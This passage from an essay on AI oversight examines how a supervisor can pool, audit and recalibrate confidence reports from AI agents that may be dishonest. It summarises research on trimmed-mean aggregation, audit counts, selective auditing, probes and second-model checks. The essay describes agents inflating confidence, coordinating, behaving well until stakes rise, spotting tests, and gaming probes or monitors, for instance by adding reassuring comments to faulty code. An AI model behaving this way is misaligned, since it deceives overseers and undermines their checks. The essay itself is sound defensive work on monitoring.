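*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) proves limits on how well such rules can perform. In its model, each expert answers yes or no. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The dishonest ones know the true outcome and everyone else's answers, and they coordinate. The supervisor knows that at most k experts are dishonest, but not which ones.

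The benchmark for each rule is an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest answers and knows how they are related. To minimize the worst-case gap in absolute error, the best rule is a trimmed mean that discards the k highest and k lowest answers, unless the dishonest share exceeds a cap, in which case the best rule is to ignore the experts.

When success and failure are equally likely and honest experts are equally good at recognizing both, the cap simplifies to:

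largest dishonest share = 1 − 1 / (2 × accuracy)

At the cap on dishonest experts, honest experts who are right make up half of the panel on average. With any more dishonest experts, wrong answers can outnumber right ones.

| Accuracy of each honest agent | Largest dishonest share | Dishonest agents tolerated in a panel of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 17% | 0 |
| 70% | 29% | 1 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 1 |
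| 90% | 44% | 2 |

The cap also depends on the base rate. If 70% of plans succeed, the cap for agents that are 80% accurate falls from 37.5% to 25%. An honest "no" is weaker evidence when most plans succeed, so fewer dishonest agents are needed to make a "no" worthless. Adding agents doesn't help if the dishonest share stays the same. In the worst case, twenty dishonest agents in a hundred do as much harm as one in five.

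The best rule for squared error is cautious even when all the agents agree. Suppose half of all plans succeed, one of five agents may be dishonest, and honest agents are right 80% of the time. If all five say yes, the rule returns only 0.73. For it to return 0.95, each honest agent would have to be right at least 96% of the time. The rule is this cautious because it also guards against honest agents making the same mistake. If the supervisor doesn't know how accurate the agents are, the safest rule under squared error is to return the base rate every time.

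Guo and Kong tested the squared-error rule on 100 image classifiers, adding dishonest ones that always contradicted the honest majority. The rule did better than simple averaging and slightly better than a majority vote. When there were only a few dishonest classifiers and they answered at random, simple averaging did better because the rule was too conservative. The guarantees cover only yes/no answers. For more general reports and less restricted evidence, Guo and Kong found that even a small dishonest group can do serious damage.

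These rules can protect the supervisor if an attacker takes over one agent, or if one developer has trained its model badly. They can't help when all five agents gain from delegation, because all five may then be dishonest. The supervisor should also count copies of one model as a group, because three copies that exaggerate together control the median.

### Agents with an opposing stake

If every agent wants delegation, the supervisor could add agents that gain when it refuses to delegate. Krishna and Morgan's result on experts with opposite biases supports this idea, and so does the history of New York's election betting markets. Between 1880 and 1944, Democrats and Republicans openly bet against each other there, and newspapers often accused both parties of manipulating the odds. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices in presidential races usually returned to their earlier range within days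 of these accusations. The betting favorite won nearly every presidential election. But many professional gamblers and stockbrokers also traded in these markets, so the accuracy may not have come from the rivalry between the parties.

In the market for the smaller migration, an opposing agent would have good reason to correct a price of 0.90 on a plan with a 0.68 chance of success. It would earn 18 units from the bet, plus whatever it gains from the refusal. But it would also have a reason to block good plans. If the price is correctly at 0.97, pushing it just below the threshold of 0.90 costs only about 4 units on average, much less than the 18 it costs to push the bad plan up to 0.90. If it succeeds, the supervisor spends $5,000 on its staff to avoid an expected loss of $1,500. Agents that want delegation could profit by pushing the price back up, so the result might depend on who traded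 last.

Opposing exaggerations don't reliably cancel in a pool either. Suppose two agents report 0.999, two report 0.001, and one with no stake reports 0.68. Both the mean and the log-odds mean are 0.54, because the four extreme reports average 0.50 and pull the result toward that value. The median is 0.68, but it depends entirely on one agent's report, so the supervisor might as well find an agent with no stake and ask only that one.

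An opposing agent may be hard to hold accountable, because the supervisor never learns whether the blocked plans would have succeeded. It also needs to be kept away from the systems involved, because it would have a reason to cause failures that make its warnings look justified. If it learned from the same text as the other agents, it may miss the same warning signs they do.

The supervisor can avoid some of these problems by rewarding the opposing agent for faults that others can confirm, rather than for low probabilities or refusals. If the agent lists customer names that the migration would shorten, a staff member can test a few in minutes. The agent then has a reason to search hard for faults but gains nothing by exaggerating how likely the plan is to fail.

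## Audits and track records: learning which agents to believe

A staff member who tests a few shortened customer names is doing a small audit. An audit checks the true outcome without relying on the agents' reports, so it can settle questions that no rule for pooling those reports can.

A supervisor cannot reliably measure how well calibrated an agent is from its confidence reports alone. Suppose two agents send the supervisor the same list of numbers, but 90% of the plans that the first agent rates at 0.90 succeed, while only 40% of the plans that the second rates at 0.90 do. Any calculation from that list gives the same answer for both agents, so it must be badly wrong about at least one. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this result, which also covers a second AI model that grades the first one's work without access to true outcomes. The result concerns the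 worst case, so reports can still be informative. When Wang tested three models on a large multiple-choice benchmark, their more confident answers were right more often, but confidence was a poor guide to the size of the calibration error.

### What outcomes reveal

Once the supervisor knows how plans turned out, it can recalibrate each agent separately. If only 70% of the plans that an agent rates at 0.90 succeed, the supervisor can read that agent's 0.90 as 0.70, whether the agent is overconfident or inflating its reports. The 20-point gap reaches two standard errors after about 21 audits of such plans.

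It takes many more audits to distinguish overconfidence from inflation, which may grow with the agent's stake. Suppose that, of the plans an agent rates at 0.90, 80% succeed when it has no stake and 70% succeed when it has one. That difference reaches two standard errors only after about 150 audits in each condition.

The supervisor can also use outcomes to estimate how often the agents fail together, but only by auditing them on the same tasks, and a few tasks give an imprecise estimate. If two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.391 over 12 shared tasks, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. With five reports of 0.90, whether to delegate depends on where in that range the true correlation lies, so the supervisor needs more than 12 tasks to decide.

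### How many audits are enough

The supervisor wants to delegate only if the failure rate is below 5%. Suppose it audits randomly chosen plans from the group it is considering delegating, and every one succeeds. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 audits without a failure rule out a failure rate above 5% at 95% confidence. If one plan fails, the supervisor needs 93 audits in total to reach the same conclusion, and if two fail, it needs 124.

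Good agents often fail this test. A panel whose plans fail 2% of the time has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 audits without a failure.

More reliable agents also take more audits to check. Wang proves that if the number of audits times the failure rate is well below 1, no method can reliably detect a calibration error as large as the failure rate. This product reaches 1 at 20 audits for a 5% failure rate and at 100 audits for a 1% failure rate.

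Auditing five agents on the same 12 tasks produces 60 results, but if the agents always fail together, these amount to only 12 independent checks, and 12 successes rule out only failure rates above 22%. If the correlation between the agents' failures is 0.391, the 60 results are equivalent to roughly 23 independent ones, which rule out failure rates above about 12% if all are successes. Giving each agent a different set of 12 tasks would provide 60 separate checks of the agents' average failure rate, but still only 12 checks of each agent, and the supervisor could not learn from them whether the agents fail together.

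Audits can be expensive, because the supervisor would normally refuse many of the plans whose outcomes it needs to see. If it delegates a migration with a true 0.90 chance of success just to see the result, it loses $5,000 more on average than if its staff did the work. Doing this 59 times would cost an average of $295,000 extra. Trying each plan on a full copy of the database should be much cheaper, but the results apply only if the agents behave the same way on the copy.

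Using AI auditors may save less than it seems. Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults escape both, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) shows that one auditor built on a different model and different tools can outperform any number of auditors that share the agent's model and tools.

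People must also check the AI auditor before the supervisor can correct for its mistakes. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on multiple-choice questions. Even under idealized assumptions, only six of the pairings would need fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample. When most answers are right, a judge can score high on accuracy by accepting nearly every answer.

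### Where to spend a few audits

Auditing the plans or agents with the lowest confidence works only if low confidence indicates a higher risk of failure. Suppose a supervisor can audit one of two agents. One reports a confidence of 0.70 and fails 30% of the time, while the other reports 0.95.

| True failure rate of the agent that reports 0.95 | Chance of finding a failure by auditing the less confident agent | Chance by auditing at random |
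| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 35% |

If the confident agent fails more than 30% of the time, auditing the less confident agent is worse than auditing one at random, because the supervisor would keep checking the honest agent and miss the one that exaggerates.

Real models can be this badly miscalibrated. In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) compared 18 language models on difficult programming tasks. When one model was right and another was wrong, the more confident of the two was right only 42% of the time.

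The problem is worse when agents gain from being trusted, because if they know that low confidence attracts audits, they have another reason to report high confidence. Audit rules therefore have to account for how agents will respond to them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, studies a decision-maker that commits to an audit policy in advance, assuming that the agents will respond in the way that is worst for it.

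One safeguard is to add random checks of confident plans. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, develop a rule that works as follows:

1. The supervisor sets a target, such as letting at most 10% of all failures go unaudited.
2. It audits every plan whose confidence score is below a moving threshold, and a random 5% of the rest.
3. When an audit below the threshold finds a failure, the threshold falls slightly.
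4. When a random check above the threshold finds one, the threshold rises sharply, because that failure probably represents about 20 others.

With these numbers, a failure found by a random check moves the threshold 170 times as far as a failure found below the threshold. The rule approaches its target even if the scores are uncalibrated and the agents adapt to earlier audits, as long as the agents can't predict the random checks and the auditor is always right.

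However, the guarantee is tight only when many failures are expected. With a step size of 0.05, the rule could miss its target by up to 40 divided by the expected number of failures, so the supervisor would need 1,000 expected failures to guarantee a result within 4 percentage points. The guarantee also limits the share of failures that escape audit, not the failure rate among delegated plans. If 300 of 1,000 plans would fail, a 10% target allows 30 to escape. If the supervisor delegates 600 plans without an audit, those 30 are 5% of them, which meets its 5% limit, but if it delegates only 400, they are 7.5%.

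Gibbs and colleagues also prove that if any failures receive the highest possible confidence score, no threshold rule with a 10% target can guarantee to skip more than about 10% of the audits under the worst possible sequence of plans. A rule can skip many more if the plans come from a stable source, but to guard against agents that may change at any time, a supervisor has to run most of those extra audits.

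### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

Miscalibrated confidence can still help the supervisor estimate overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues sort a model's answers by stated confidence, audit a random sample at each level, and weight the accuracy found at each level by that level's share of all answers. The estimate is valid even if confidence is badly miscalibrated, because the method uses confidence only to group the answers. Grouping helps as long as the groups differ in accuracy, even if the more confident answers are less accurate.

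They simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the model was 80.5% accurate. With 200 audits, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they divided the audits equally among confidence levels, but 2.46 points when they divided them in proportion to the number of answers at each level. Equal division worked badly because most answers fell into a few levels, which then received too few audits.

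Both designs grouped answers by confidence, so the improvement came from how the researchers divided the audits among the groups. A simple random sample of 200 answers, which ignores confidence, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Grouping with proportional audits therefore helped about as much as 50 extra audits, while grouping with equal numbers of audits was much worse than the random sample.

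These results are consistent with the danger of auditing only the least confident agents. Such audits provide no information about the confident reports, whereas Choi and colleagues sample every confidence level. If inflation pushes every report to 0.90, their method has only one group and becomes ordinary random sampling, which is less precise but still valid.

For the supervisor of the migration, accuracy on plans near its threshold matters more than overall accuracy, so it should concentrate random audits on those plans. Wang's results support this targeting. Halving the error in a calibration estimate takes about eight times as many audits if the supervisor takes plans as they come, but only four times as many if it can choose which confidence levels to test.

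### Delegating only when the record supports it

A supervisor can build this caution into its decision rule. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up past debates in which the leading answer had a similar probability and a similar lead over the second-place answer. It calculates how often the leading answer was right in those debates, then subtracts one allowance for differences between them and the current debate and another for chance. The system acts if the result is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person.

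On four benchmarks, it acted on 28% to 84% of the questions, and 89% to 97% of those answers were right. On MuSR, a harder benchmark with fewer past cases, it acted on only 9% of the questions. It was less cautious on GPQA, the smallest benchmark, where it acted on 53% of the questions and was right on 83% of those.

On the four main benchmarks, the formal guarantee allowed wrong actions on 22% to 38% of all questions, while the actual rates were between 2% and 4%. An ordinary confidence threshold, tuned to act equally often, was about as accurate as the method. The method's advantage is that the supervisor sets the acceptable risk in advance.

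The system used at most 512 past cases for each decision. With 512 cases, its allowance for chance was 0.077, so the bound would have been only 0.923 even if all of them had succeeded. Reaching a threshold of 0.95 would take about 1,200 similar cases without a failure, compared with 59 in the simple test. Most of the difference arises because the system uses a general formula that is very conservative when failures are rare. The rest arises because the system checks several rounds and group sizes.

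Armstrong's method, MARGIN, instead adjusts each agent's confidence as outcomes arrive. It divides reports into three bands and keeps running averages of the agent's accuracy and stated confidence in each. If an agent has been right 60% of the time in a band where it claimed 90% on average, MARGIN multiplies its next report in that band by 0.60/0.90, so a report of 0.90 becomes 0.60. When a band has little data, MARGIN relies more on the agent's record in the other bands. Each new outcome has a weight of 4%, so the averages mainly reflect the last 25 or so outcomes in the band.

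Armstrong also used these corrections to weight the votes of 18 models, which raised the accuracy of the chosen programs by 4.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 14.0 on another. On a third, the difference could have been due to chance.

A supervisor that sees outcomes only for delegated plans would benefit much less from this method. When Armstrong revealed only the outcome of the agent with the highest corrected confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose by 30 to 34 points.

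An agent could also lose the supervisor's trust through bad luck. Suppose its accuracy and stated confidence in the top band both average 0.97. After one failure, the supervisor adjusts the agent's next report of 0.97 down to 0.93 and refuses the plan. Eight successes would bring the adjusted figure back above 0.95, but the supervisor will never see them unless it audits some of the plans it refuses.

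### When the tasks or the stakes change

These methods respond differently to a change of task. The act-or-defer guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, so a record built on small migrations doesn't justify delegating large ones. MARGIN can adapt once it has outcomes from the new tasks. When Armstrong switched nine models from easy programming problems to hard ones, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 67 points. MARGIN reduced it to 12 or 13 points, depending on the earlier tasks, and did better than five other running corrections. Armstrong tested sudden changes, but not gradual ones or agents that adapt strategically. The random checks in Gibbs and colleagues' rule would detect either kind of change after enough failures.

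None of these methods protects the supervisor from an agent that reports accurately until the stakes rise. Suppose an agent has handled 500 small migrations well and then exaggerates its confidence in one that could destroy the company's records. The act-or-defer rule would compare this migration with small ones that produced similar confidence, and MARGIN would apply a correction learned from the small ones. Gibbs and colleagues' rule counts every failure equally, so the disaster could be one of the few failures it misses. In the Confidence Game, a strategic agent stops protecting its reputation in the last round, and a valuable enough plan could have the same effect.

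Random audits may miss the rare plans with stakes high enough to change an agent's behavior. If one plan in 1,000 is like this, a random sample of 59 plans would include none of them 94% of the time. The supervisor should therefore keep a separate record for high-stakes plans. If it sees only five a year, collecting 59 clean audits would take almost 12 years, so it should keep checking each one before anything irreversible happens. Realistic simulations could provide more cases, but a capable agent might recognize them as tests.

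### Signals that do not depend on the agent's word

Another approach is to predict success without asking the agent how confident it is. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) trained probes on the internal activity of three small coding models. One probe averaged the activity at the end of each action and predicted whether the whole task would succeed.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. Across three models and three types of task, the probe scored between 0.65 and 0.84. In eight of the nine combinations, it beat the best method based on the model's output probabilities.

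The difference between an AUROC of 0.65 and one of 0.84 is large for the supervisor. Suppose 70% of plans succeed and the signal is normally distributed with the same spread for successes and failures. A signal with an AUROC of 0.84 would raise about 15% of plans above the 0.95 threshold, while one with an AUROC of 0.65 would raise almost none.

Probes require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its agents usually lacks. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) avoid this requirement by giving the agent's proposed action to a second, open model. They measure the probability that this model assigns to answering "yes" when asked whether the action is correct, or to the details of the action, rather than asking it for a confidence figure.

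On 139 difficult programming problems, the second model's signal had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Across five other datasets, the average advantage was only 0.022. The signal helped most where the agent was confidently wrong. Asking an agent to try again was a weaker check, because two of the agents repeated the same action about 95% of the time. But a second model can make the same mistakes as the agent, and it is unlikely to flag those.

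These signals still need audits, because the supervisor can't convert a ranking of plans into probabilities of success without outcomes. Wang also proves that access to a model's internals doesn't remove the need for true outcomes.

Neither study tested agents trained to score well on the signal. An agent can't raise a probe's score by stating a higher number, but training changes the internal activity that the probe reads. If a developer rewarded high probe scores, training could favor activity that scores high even when the task fails. Training the agent wouldn't change the second model's weights, but the agent could learn to write plans that the second model rates highly, for example by adding reassuring comments to faulty code.

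Choosing among finished agents by their scores creates a milder form of the same pressure. So does showing an agent its score, although Zhao and colleagues found that this raised agents' task completion rates by 12 to 14 percentage points on two benchmarks. A supervisor that wants an independent check should keep at least one signal out of training, selection and feedback. It should also audit a random sample of the plans that the signal rates as safe, because a rising failure rate among them would show that the signal no longer works.
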